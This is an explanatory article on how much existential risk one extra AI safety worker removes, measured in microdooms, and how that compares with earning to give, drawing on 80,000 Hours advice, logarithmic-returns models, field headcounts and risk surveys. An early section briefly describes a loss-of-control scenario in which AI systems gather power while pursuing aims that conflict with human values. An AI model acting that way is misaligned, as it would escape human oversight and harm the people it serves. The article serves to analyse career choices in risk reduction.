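# How much an average worker reduces AI risk, and how that compares with earning to give

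## The choice between working on AI risk and paying others to

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Prominent scientists and some heads of AI companies have warned that advanced artificial intelligence increases this risk, and a small field of researchers, policy specialists and campaigners works to reduce it. A person who wants to help can join that field, or earn a high salary elsewhere and fund someone else's work. Career advisers have wavered between the two options since the early 2010s, and a few people have tried to settle the question by calculation, starting from a guess at how much risk one more worker removes.

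*How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists several dangers. The first is loss of control, in which companies could build very powerful systems before anyone has adequate means of controlling them, and the systems could gather power while pursuing aims that conflict with human values. Others could arise even if AI systems obeyed people. A small group could use AI to seize power and keep it, someone could use it to engineer a deadly pathogen, or people could gradually hand over decisions until they no longer control anything important.

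80,000 Hours thinks these risks are serious enough to deserve far more attention, but it calls this view controversial and lists several objections: AI systems may turn out to be easy to steer, their makers have strong reasons to keep them safe, many past fears about new technology came to nothing, and "existential" is an extremely high bar. Readers who find these objections convincing will estimate that the risk is low. That limits every later estimate, since no worker can remove more risk than there is.

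Direct work means a job whose holder tries to lower AI risk through the work itself. The 80,000 Hours list of such careers, as of September 2026, includes technical safety research, government policy, computer security, advocacy, grantmaking, work on AI safety in China, and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training other people for the field. Operations managers count too, because a research group needs someone to hire its staff and run its office. The "average worker" in any estimate that divides the field's effect by its headcount is therefore an average across all these jobs. Not every job near AI qualifies. 80,000 Hours considers a job at a leading AI company an important option, but one whose effects vary a great deal and are sometimes negative.

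Earning to give means taking a job for its pay in order to donate a large part of it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, people who do this typically donate 20–50% of their salary to organisations they think are highly effective, and work in a job they believe is harmless or better. A common example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who worked at Google and, with his wife Julia Wise, donated up to half of the couple's income. In the article's illustration, Kaufman earns $250,000 and donates $125,000, while a nonprofit's chief executive might earn $65,000. His donation would cover just under two such salaries, excluding overheads such as office space, though 80,000 Hours describes it as enough to pay several chief executives. In 2022 Kaufman left Google to work directly on a system that looks for new pandemics in wastewater, and the couple now expect most of their impact to come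 from their jobs.

### How the advice changed

People were earning to give before the term existed. Friedrich Engels, for example, went into textile management partly to support Karl Marx. But 80,000 Hours made the practice famous. The organisation grew out of a 2010 talk at Oxford to about two dozen people, as its co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in 2011.

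The early case for earning to give was roughly that salaries differ so much between careers that one banker can pay for more than one charity worker. It also relied on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if a given person had not taken the job. If the banker took a charity job instead, the charity would gain only the difference between the banker and the next-best applicant. Money is also easier to move between causes than a trained specialist is.

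By July 2015 the founders of 80,000 Hours had become less enthusiastic about earning to give. MacAskill published a straw poll of four staff, including himself and Todd, on what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The answers ranged from 10% to 20%. MacAskill conceded that the organisation had led with earning to give as a marketing strategy and had once believed that a large proportion of people should do it. Their view changed partly because very large donors had arrived. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, planned to spend billions over the next few decades, and research on AI safety, an obscure subject two years earlier, had attracted millions from Elon Musk and others.

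That November, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Todd called a cause talent-constrained when adding a paid worker with the right skills would produce much more progress than adding money equal to that worker's salary. A cause is funding-constrained when it lacks the money for people it would gladly hire. *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the difference with two organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for twelve months without finding anybody suitable. The other has under $1 million and has had to turn away good applicants. A donor can help the second far more easily than the first. Todd considered AI safety talent-constrained because the skills took years to acquire and few people wanted to learn them, so even higher salaries would not help much. He granted, though, that some conversion rate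 between money and talent always exists, and much of the later disagreement is about that rate.

The imbalance then grew. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion, give or take $10 billion, to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. He illustrated the surplus with partly invented numbers. A $50 billion fund could pay out 2%, or $1 billion, a year without shrinking. If the movement has 7,500 people and donors employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, wages come to $225 million a year. That leaves $775 million, compared with $125 million by the same calculation for 2015. Todd's figures covered every cause, but he thought the surplus was clearest in work on the long-term future, which includes AI. He concluded that earning to give had lost value at the margin,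 and that he would typically rather find one more well-suited project leader or grantmaker than a donor giving $3 million a year.

More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose value, Todd noted, could easily fall by 80%. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its chief, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out to earn to give, and his career advisers had held him up as a model. 80,000 Hours (2023) instead presented him as a cautionary example and expressed more doubt about trying to get extremely rich in order to donate. It also stopped listing founding new projects as a priority path, partly because less money was available. The collapse therefore damaged the reputation of earning to give, but it also made funding scarcer and so made each honest donor's money more useful.

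Two years later, Todd was recommending donations. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025), he reported that funding had not kept up with the field's growth since ChatGPT. More than half of the philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures, on the advice of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours), which had stopped supporting several kinds of work. Todd estimated that groups outside its remit faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than those within it. He was judging from one grant round he had taken part in at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million and gave over $19 million, but still left gaps. By May 2026 funding was rising, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced his interview with Todd by saying there was now "plenty of funding available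 to support ambitious projects".

The advisers made these reversals in response to how much money was available relative to people, not because of any new estimate of what a worker achieves. A handful of very rich donors largely determined how much money there was.

80,000 Hours currently favours direct work but doesn't rule out earning to give. Its guide says earning to give is not "typically the best way to make an impact", though many people should consider it. It suits people who are a good fit for a high-paying job and have no equally good option for direct work, and those who care about an area that is short of money more than talent. The guide was first published in 2014 and revised in 2023, and some of it is out of date. It still describes Bankman-Fried as charged with fraud, although a jury convicted him in November 2023. The organisation's list of careers puts earning to give under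 "other top paths", outside the group devoted to AI. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published by 80,000 Hours in late November, calls switching to full-time work on the problem "fantastic" but immediately adds that most people can't.

### What one more person adds

Comparing careers requires a unit for small changes in a large risk. One such unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% and cutting it from 70% to 60% both remove 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, even though the first halves the risk and the second reduces it by only a seventh.

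Suppose ten people work on a risk and together lower it by 10 percentage points. (These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic and are much too large for real workers.) The average contribution is the total reduction divided by the number of workers, which is one point each, or 10,000 microdooms. An eleventh person then joins. The first ten have already taken the most promising projects, so the newcomer lowers the risk by only another 0.3 points, or 3,000 microdooms. This is the marginal contribution, the difference made by adding one more person to the existing field. Using the average to estimate the effect of joining would overstate it more than threefold.

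The average can also mislead when workers contribute unequally. If one of the original ten made a breakthrough worth 5.5 points and the other nine managed half a point each, the total would still be 10 and the average still one, but the median worker would have contributed 0.5 points, or 5,000 microdooms. An estimate for "a typical safety worker" could therefore mean 10,000, 5,000 or 3,000 microdooms in the same field, depending on which figure the author meant.

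Somebody deciding whether to apply for a job needs the marginal figure, adjusted for who they are and who else has applied. If they would lower the risk by 0.3 points in the eleventh post, and the rival who would otherwise get it would lower the risk by 0.2, then hiring them lowers the risk by an extra 0.1 points.

### Two comparisons

Whether to work on AI risk or earn to give is two questions, depending on where the donations would go. A software engineer might be weighing a job in AI safety against donating to another cause, such as global health, or against donating to AI safety.

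To choose between AI safety work and donating to malaria nets, the engineer has to know how much risk one worker removes, how many lives that reduction is worth, and how many lives the donation would save. The last is the best understood. When Kaufman explained his giving to a radio station, he used a deliberately cautious $5,000 per life, based on the work of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and estimated that the couple's first million dollars to GiveWell's recommended charities had saved about 200 lives. Nobody knows the worker's effect on AI risk nearly as precisely, and the choice depends heavily on it.

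If the donation would go to AI safety, the engineer can compare the two options without counting lives saved, because both aim to reduce the same risk. A donation reduces risk only through the work it funds, so the engineer needs to know how much additional safety work the money would bring about, and how good that work would be compared with their own.

The literature on earning to give mixes these questions. In the 80,000 Hours guide, the figure of 200 lives for Kaufman bears on the comparison with another cause, while the table comparing his donations with a chief executive's salary bears on the comparison within one cause. The 2015 debate mixed them too. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argued that 50–80% of people should earn to give. According to 80,000 Hours, the main support for that figure was that the Against Malaria Foundation needs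 only a couple of people to run but can absorb millions of dollars. Todd's reply concerned causes that had money but could not find staff, so each could be right about his own case. Todd had acknowledged this in a caveat, which said that funding was indeed the main problem for readers who thought cash transfers to the very poor were the best option. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, his 2018 clarification, said that global health in general is much shorter of funds than work on global catastrophes, so earning to give suits it better.

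Confusing the choice of cause with the choice between working and donating leads to bad inferences. Even proof that a safety worker does more good than an engineer who donates generously to malaria nets would not give the engineer a reason to resign, since the engineer could donate to AI safety instead. A sceptic who thinks safety work achieves almost nothing has a good reason to buy nets, but no reason to prefer funding safety work over doing it.

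## How one worker's share of the risk reduction is calculated

We can't observe the field both with and without a given worker, so every estimate of a worker's marginal contribution relies on an assumed curve. The curve shows how much existential risk the whole field removes at different sizes, and its slope at the current size estimates how much one more person would remove. Drawing the curve requires the number of people now in the field, a guess at how much risk a field of some given size removes, and a rule for how quickly the gains shrink as people join.

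### A logarithmic curve and a straight line

One set of models, whose author warns that they are very naive, starts from a field of 350 people. The author supposes that an ideal field would have 100,000, and that it would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points compared with no field at all. Between those sizes, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the headcount. If n is the current number of workers, N the ideal number and A the absolute risk reduction at the ideal size, the field's effect is

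E(n) = A · ln(n) / ln(N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm goes up by the same amount every time n grows by the same factor. With these numbers, each tenfold expansion removes four percentage points of risk. Growing from one worker to 10 removes four points, and so does growing from 10,000 to 100,000, although the first expansion takes nine extra people and the last takes 90,000.

The slope of this curve, and so the effect of one more worker, is

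A / (n · ln N)

The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so the calculation is 0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.5), which gives 0.0000496, or just under 50 microdooms (the author reports 49).

The guess at the ideal size has little effect on the answer. If the ideal field had 10 million people, a hundred times as many, the answer would only fall to 35 microdooms. The current headcount matters much more, since doubling it halves the answer. The answer is also directly proportional to A, which is purely an assumption here. The formula implies that the first 350 workers had already removed about 10 percentage points of risk, half of what the ideal field could achieve, with 0.35% of its staff. Readers who find that hard to believe can choose a smaller A. If A is one percentage point instead of 20, an extra worker removes about 2.5 microdooms.

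The same author also tried a linear model, which assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would remove a further 10 percentage points of risk and that every newcomer contributes equally. Each of the 9,650 newcomers would then remove 10% / 9,650, or about 10 microdooms.

The linear model gives a lower figure than the logarithmic model for the next person to join, but a higher one for newcomers once the field passes about 1,700 people. Under the logarithmic model, the same expansion to 10,000 people reduces risk by less than six percentage points in total, and the ten-thousandth worker contributes under two microdooms. The linear model therefore gives more support to arguments for a very large field, while the logarithmic model gives more support to persuading one person to apply this year, at least while the field is small.

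The author concluded that an additional professional removes at least one microdoom on every model. On the logarithmic curve, this holds until the field reaches about 17,000 people if A is 20 points, but only until about 870 if A is one point.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The assumption is older than the microdoom. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how to prioritize problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumed that people solve a problem once the resources they have spent on it reach a threshold, and get nothing before that. For these problems, even the threshold's order of magnitude is unknown. As a rough test, he suggested that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

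A person that ignorant can spread their belief evenly over a logarithmic scale, from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that could plausibly be necessary. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and one more unit of effort adds 1 / (z · ln(y/x)) to that chance. Setting x to one worker, y to the ideal workforce and z to the current one, and multiplying by A, gives exactly the logarithmic model above.

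This derivation suggests that 50 microdooms could mean a chance of about one in 4,000 that an extra worker tips the field from failure to success, where success lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. It need not mean that each worker reliably removes a small amount of risk. Nearly every worker could turn out to have made no difference, and the field would still have been worth staffing. Thinking in terms of chances also helps avoid the common mistake of reasoning from a single best guess about how hard the problem is. Such a guess credits an extra worker with the full 20 points if it puts the world just short of a solution, and with nothing if it puts the world far short. Allowing for uncertainty about the threshold gives an answer somewhere between the two.

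The microdoom model leaves out a refinement that Cotton-Barratt added. If people have already spent z on the problem without solving it, and would have noticed success, they know that the threshold lies above z. The chance that the next unit succeeds then rises to 1 / (z · ln(y/z)). With z at 350 workers and y at an ideal of 100,000, this roughly doubles the estimate, to about 100 microdooms. The refinement applies only if AI safety is a single unsolved problem. If it is a collection of problems, and work on some of them has already lowered the risk, the simpler formula fits better.

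In 2015, Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for collections of problems, which is a law only in the sense that Moore's law is. It covers both research fields and lobbying for a range of related policies, so it is a reasonable candidate for modelling work on AI risk, which includes both.

Cotton-Barratt set out the reasoning behind it in a companion essay. If the difficulties of a field's problems range over several orders of magnitude, there will be about as many problems that take 100 to 1,000 worker-years as problems that take 10 to 100. If the harder problems are also no more valuable on the whole, solving them takes ten times as much work for the same benefit, so each tenfold increase in effort produces the same gain.

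The result holds approximately whether researchers always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost or simply take the easiest first. If they work on all the problems in parallel, returns fall a little more slowly. In one of his spreadsheet examples with 100 problems, doubling effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, whereas a pure logarithm would have halved it.

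Some evidence for logarithmic returns comes from other fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern. But nobody has comparable data on reductions in existential risk, and a field could publish at a steady rate without reducing that risk.

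Cotton-Barratt wrote that the logarithmic law can fail near the start of a field, where returns may be higher than it predicts, and near the end. It also fails when one discovery is worth far more than the next best. He cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in young fields. Cotton-Barratt doubted, however, how well a count of contributors tracks progress. AI safety had perhaps 30 full-time researchers in 2015, so it is hard to call the field mature, and therefore hard to be confident that its returns are logarithmic.

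Funders assume logarithmic returns anyway. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy has described its view of the returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default" and cited Cotton-Barratt's model. For GiveWell's work in global health, Open Philanthropy has used a curve that flattens much more slowly than a logarithmic one.

### Averages in place of margins

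Under the logarithmic model, the average contribution is A · ln(n) / (n · ln N), which is ln(n) times the marginal contribution. With 350 workers, ln(n) is 5.9, so the average is about 290 microdooms, while the next person would add fewer than 50. With 1,100 workers, the average is seven times the marginal contribution.

The microdoom models include estimates of both the average worker's contribution and a newcomer's. One model divides a 10-percentage-point reduction in risk unequally among 350 people, for a mean of 286 microdooms per worker. This does not conflict with the 49 microdooms from the logarithmic model, because the 286 is an average contribution and the 49 is an estimate of what a newcomer would add.

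In 2022, someone considering a career in AI safety made a similar mistake in a table estimating the value of such a career under various beliefs about AI and the long-term future. In the columns where safety work mattered, they assumed the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. They divided that chance by the number of people expected to be in the field and took the result as the effect of joining.

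A reader objected that this was an average. The reader argued that a community of 500 surely has much more than half the chance of success of a community of 1,000, so the second 500 people must add less than the first. The reader suggested spreading the chance of making a difference over successive doublings of the field's total effort, but did not expect this to change the results dramatically. If each doubling cut the risk by 5–10% of its current level, the results might be only a bit smaller than those in the table.

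The table's author accepted the point and added a correction factor to the spreadsheet. It assumes that each new worker adds a fixed percentage less than the one before. The author sets that percentage from an estimate of how much the field would lose if it were half the size, a sensible question for experts because it is easier to imagine than the effect of one person. The correction can be large. If half the field could achieve 70% of what the whole field does, a newcomer adds 38% as much as the average worker. If half could achieve 90%, a newcomer adds about 5% as much.

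The choice of curve affects the estimate of a newcomer's contribution, even when people agree on how much of its effect a field would keep at half its size. On the logarithmic curve, halving a field of 350 workers leaves 88% of its effect, and a newcomer contributes 17% as much as the average worker. On an exponential curve with the same 88%, a newcomer contributes about 7% as much.

Another participant thought the correction was over-precise, because nobody knows the shape of the curve and it may bend upwards in places. One brilliant researcher might have no chance of making AI safe alone, but an organisation built around that person might manage it, so the fiftieth colleague could matter more than the second. Research organisations sometimes become more productive as they expand. AI Impacts, a research group, describes a framework in which an organisation may become more efficient as it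 grows to some threshold and less efficient beyond it.

That reply is right about the uncertainty, but it does not rescue the average. If the curve bends upwards at the field's current size, a newcomer could be worth more than the average, and if it bends downwards, less. Only on a straight line from zero are the two equal. Most people who have thought about research expect returns to diminish overall. How quickly they diminish is the harder matter, and it makes a large difference. Suppose that 350 workers remove 10 points of risk between them, and that the field then grows to 1,100 along the same curve. The next worker's contribution, in microdooms, would be:

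| Shape of the curve | At 350 workers | At 1,100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from zero | 286 | 286 |
| Curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell | 179 | 116 |
| Square root, as in young fields | 143 | 81 |
| Logarithm | 49 | 16 |

Doubling the resources lowers the value of the next unit by 23% on the GiveWell curve, compared with 50% on the logarithmic curve. Open Philanthropy chose the GiveWell curve for global health spending, and there is no reason to expect AI safety to follow it. The straight line soon becomes implausible, because it implies that 1,100 workers would remove 31 percentage points of risk. The square root is plausible for a young field, however, and at 1,100 workers it makes a newcomer five times as valuable as the logarithm does.

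Even the rule that the average contribution is ln(n) times the marginal one depends on a convenient choice to start the curve at a single worker. Taken literally, the logarithmic model implies that the first worker achieves nothing and the second removes 1.2 points of risk. If the curve started at ten workers instead, the ratio of average to marginal contribution at 350 workers would be 3.6, not 5.9. The model is therefore most reliable for small changes around the field's present size, and least reliable for the total effect of everyone since the beginning.

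### Risk reduction per doubling

The estimator can avoid the total altogether. Instead of guessing what an ideal field would achieve, it is enough to guess the tractability of the problem, in the form of how much the risk would fall if the work done on it doubled. Let P be the existential risk from AI as things stand, and r the fraction of it that a doubling would remove. A doubling then cuts the risk by P·r. One worker joining n others is a small part of a doubling, about 1 / (n · ln 2) of one, so the newcomer removes

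P·r / (n · ln 2)

Suppose the risk is 10%, the field has 1,100 people, and doubling the field would cut the risk by a twentieth, to 9.5%. One more worker then reduces the risk by 0.10 × 0.05 / (1,100 × 0.693), or about 6.6 microdooms. If doubling the field would cut the risk by a tenth instead, the figure is about 13.

This is still a logarithmic model, but with different inputs. The earlier assumptions, 20 points of risk and an ideal field of 100,000, amount to 1.2 points per doubling. The example here uses half a point per doubling, so it gives 6.6 microdooms, compared with 16 from the earlier inputs for a field of the same size. The second form is better in that people can argue separately about inputs that the first form combines in A. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe will lower P, and someone who thinks safety research is mostly useless will lower r.

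P must be the total risk over all time, because a microdoom is a change in that total. Two people can agree on how much safety work lowers the risk over the next decade and still disagree on the number of microdooms if one expects the danger to end with that decade and the other expects it to last for centuries.

The right value of n is less obvious. Headcount is easy to find, but it leaves out earlier research that is still useful. A technique developed in 2021 may still help in 2026, and so may the people its developer trained. The reader who objected to the 2022 table proposed counting doublings of cumulative effort, adjusted for quality. There is a good argument for this. If old work keeps its value, doubling the staff for one year adds to the total work available when it is needed but does not double it.

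Suppose the field has grown by 25% a year and 1,100 people work in it now. Its total to date is then about 5,500 worker-years, and five more years of the same growth will bring it to nearly 17,000. Somebody who joins for those five years contributes five worker-years. With the same 10% risk and 5% cut per doubling, now applied to accumulated work, that person removes about 2.1 microdooms, a third of what the headcount formula gives. Most of the difference arises because the headcount formula treats the field as fixed at its present size, whereas the work of future colleagues will reduce a recruit's share of the total by the time it matters.

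Some old work loses its value. Some safety research concerns AI systems that nobody uses any more, and policy papers date quickly. If all work became worthless after a year, current headcount would be the right measure. Work presumably loses its value more slowly than that, so on these inputs the right figure for a five-year stint is probably between 2.1 and 6.6 microdooms.

None of the microdoom formulas account for when the research would otherwise have been done. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that research nobody does now will often get done later, so doing it now brings it forward. In his example from medicine, funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months, and extra research today moves the field slightly ahead of where it would otherwise be. For AI risk, an earlier result helps only if it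 arrives before the systems that need it.

### How many people already work on AI risk

Every version of the calculation divides by the size of the field, but nobody has an authoritative count. In 2022 one analyst listed the organisations working on AI safety and estimated the number of full-time-equivalent researchers at each. The analyst estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in other areas such as governance, or 400 in total. The unrounded total was 363, close to the 350 used in the microdoom models. The estimate had a lower bound of 140 and an upper bound of 761.

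The same analyst repeated the estimate in September 2025 and got about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The analyst found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then made an informed guess based on each one's staff page, LinkedIn profile and publications. On the fitted curve, the number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. The total estimate rose faster, from 400 to 1,100 in three years, partly because the newer list included more organisations.

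Several people who worked in the field disputed the figures. The list gave 10 people for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Someone else thought that Google DeepMind had more than 40 safety researchers, not 30. Chinese groups were largely missing from the list. The list also overcounted in places. It originally included one organisation twice, and it gave 25 people for a Cambridge centre, although a staff member there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

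One reader noticed that the analyst's estimates for earlier years rose between the two editions. If the current figure needs a similar upward revision, the field had between 1,650 and 2,200 people in 2025, which is 50–100% more than estimated. This inference is less reliable than it looks, because the newer edition assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. That assumption inflates the estimates for early years even if the original list missed nobody.

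A more serious problem is that the list covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, while many people do such work elsewhere, particularly in universities. Another group used a language model to sort every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, and classed 999 of the papers from the first two conferences of 2026 as AI safety. Of the 954 it could retrieve in full, only 150 had a verified link to one of the safety organisations or funders it tracked. The group's definition was broad, and its search missed some links. Even so, much of the published safety research evidently comes from people such a list would miss.

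In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours similarly estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It cites the count of 1,100 but says this may be an undercount for the same reason. It compares its estimate with the 3,000–4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. Todd has said he is "pretty confident", based on his knowledge of the organisations, that the number working on misalignment alone is in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, but they were still unpublished when he wrote.

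The most thorough attempt so far took place in spring 2026, when MATS Research, which runs a training programme for safety researchers, paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its staff and spending. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) give no total, which is left to a formal MATS report expected later in the year, but they do show why counting is difficult. One funder held senior positions at four different organisations, so a careless count would have included him four times. One charity helps young researchers work on many of the world's problems, and only 10–25% of its effort goes to AI. The contractor also did weeks of full-scale work on the field without being included in any organisation's headcount.

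The field therefore plausibly has between 1,100 and a few thousand workers. All figures in the table below are in microdooms. The logarithmic columns keep the original assumptions of a 20-point reduction and an ideal field of 100,000 workers, and the last column assumes a 10% risk and a 5% cut per doubling.

| Workers in the field | Next worker, logarithmic model | Average worker, logarithmic model | Next worker, per-doubling model |
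|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 50 | 291 | 21 |
| 1,100 | 16 | 111 | 6.6 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 66 | 3.6 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 46 | 2.4 |

Often-repeated figures of around 50 microdooms for one more career were therefore out of date by 2025, even if every other assumption behind them was right, because growth alone had cut them by two thirds.

Using a lower row of the table is valid only if the extra people it counts are comparable to the newcomer. Suppose that 1,100 people work on AI risk full-time and another 1,900 spend a fifth of their time on it. That is 3,000 people but only 1,480 full-time equivalents. For someone who plans to join full-time, the right number to use is 1,480, which gives about 12 microdooms on the logarithmic model. For someone who expects to spend a fifth of their time on the problem, the calculation is the same, but the result is divided by five.

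## Whether safety work lowers the risk, and by how much

The per-doubling formula uses the number of workers in the field, which people can try to count. It also needs the current risk, P, and the fraction of that risk that doubling the work would remove, r, both of which are matters of opinion. The formula assumes that r is positive, which some people in the field doubt.

### How high the risk is

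The best-known forecasts come from a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events) debated their forecasts in teams. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 88 superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and 29 AI experts gave a median of 3%.

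In a follow-up survey, participants had to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected in 2022, so these conditional figures are probably the better guide. Skilled forecasters also disagree with one another. In 2022, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%.

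In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of its question asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the definition of existential risk. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, according to its *FAQ*, but Kauk still used the 2023 answers in November 2026.

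*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives newer figures from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI killing more than 10% of people within five years, at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate for extinction was a quarter of their estimate for a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio holds, rapid progress implies a 2.5% risk of extinction. Existential risk would be higher, because it also includes people permanently losing control of their future without dying.

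People who work on the problem give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some individual estimates. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

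These people know the subject well, but many of them chose it because they were already worried. People who come to hear about the danger are selected in a similar way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when a Harvard audience was asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event, the median answer was around 50%.

Discussion doesn't narrow disagreement much either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed discussed their differences. Afterwards, the worried group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

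Asking a chatbot for P won't help. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. About a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably averaging what people had written, which removes most of the disagreement.

### When the risk is very low or very high

If the risk is tiny, a worker can't reduce it by much. If the field has 1,100 people and each doubling cuts the risk by a tenth, one more worker removes half a microdoom at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, compared with 13 if the risk is 10%. Work on AI may still compare well with work on other risks. The tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, and both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

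A very high risk can also reduce a worker's effect, even though the formula's estimate rises with risk, reaching 118 microdooms at a risk of 90%. People who think catastrophe is 90% likely usually do so because they believe the technical problem is very hard or that companies will not use the solution. They should not also assume that doubling the field would remove a tenth of the risk.

In a May 2021 survey, people working on long-term AI risk estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their operators wanted. They also estimated how likely this was to happen because too little technical safety research was done. One respondent answered 90% to the first question and 20% to the second, explaining that avoiding disaster would take far more than technical research. On those answers, technical research could lower the risk by at most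 20 percentage points.

One way to allow for this is to assume that each doubling cuts the odds of catastrophe by a fixed fraction, instead of the probability. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a risk of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Cutting the second by a tenth gives 8.1 to 1, which is still a risk of 89%, so the doubling removes one point and not nine. If f is the fraction by which a doubling cuts the odds, one more worker removes about

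P · (1 − P) · k / (n · ln 2), where k = −ln(1 − f)

For a 10% cut in the odds, k is about 0.105. With 1,100 workers, the two assumptions give these results, in microdooms for one more worker:

| Risk as things stand | Doubling cuts the probability by 10% | Doubling cuts the odds by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 13 | 12 |
| 25% | 33 | 26 |
| 50% | 66 | 35 |
| 90% | 118 | 12 |
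| 99% | 130 | 1.4 |

For risk estimates up to about 10%, the choice of version hardly matters. Above that, the two columns diverge. In the odds version, a worker reduces the risk most when it is 50%, just as an hour's revision helps a student most when they are on the edge of passing. The odds version has no more evidence behind it than the original, but it doesn't assume that the people most pessimistic about AI are also the most confident in safety work.

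### What a doubling of the work would achieve

The forum reader who objected to the 2022 career table offered the figure of 5–10% per doubling as an illustration, with no data behind it. A student who estimated the value of a safety career in 2026 took 5% from that comment as a default, while admitting that nobody had measured it.

Readers can check r, the share of the risk removed by each doubling of total worker-years, against what they think the field has achieved so far. The field has accumulated about 5,500 worker-years, which is about nine doublings from its first ten. If each doubling cut the risk by 5%, the risk today is 37% lower than it would have been had the field stopped after those first ten. At 10% per doubling, it is 62% lower. Anyone who doubts that safety work has already achieved this much would need to choose a smaller r, or argue that the early work laid foundations and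 the gains are still to come.

A survey from August 2020 gives a rough check on how much safety work lowers the risk. In it, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and their mean answer was 23%. When they assumed that effective altruists and like-minded people would put no further work or money into the problem, the mean was 32%. On average, then, they expected that work and money to lower the risk by nine percentage points, or 28% of what it would otherwise be.

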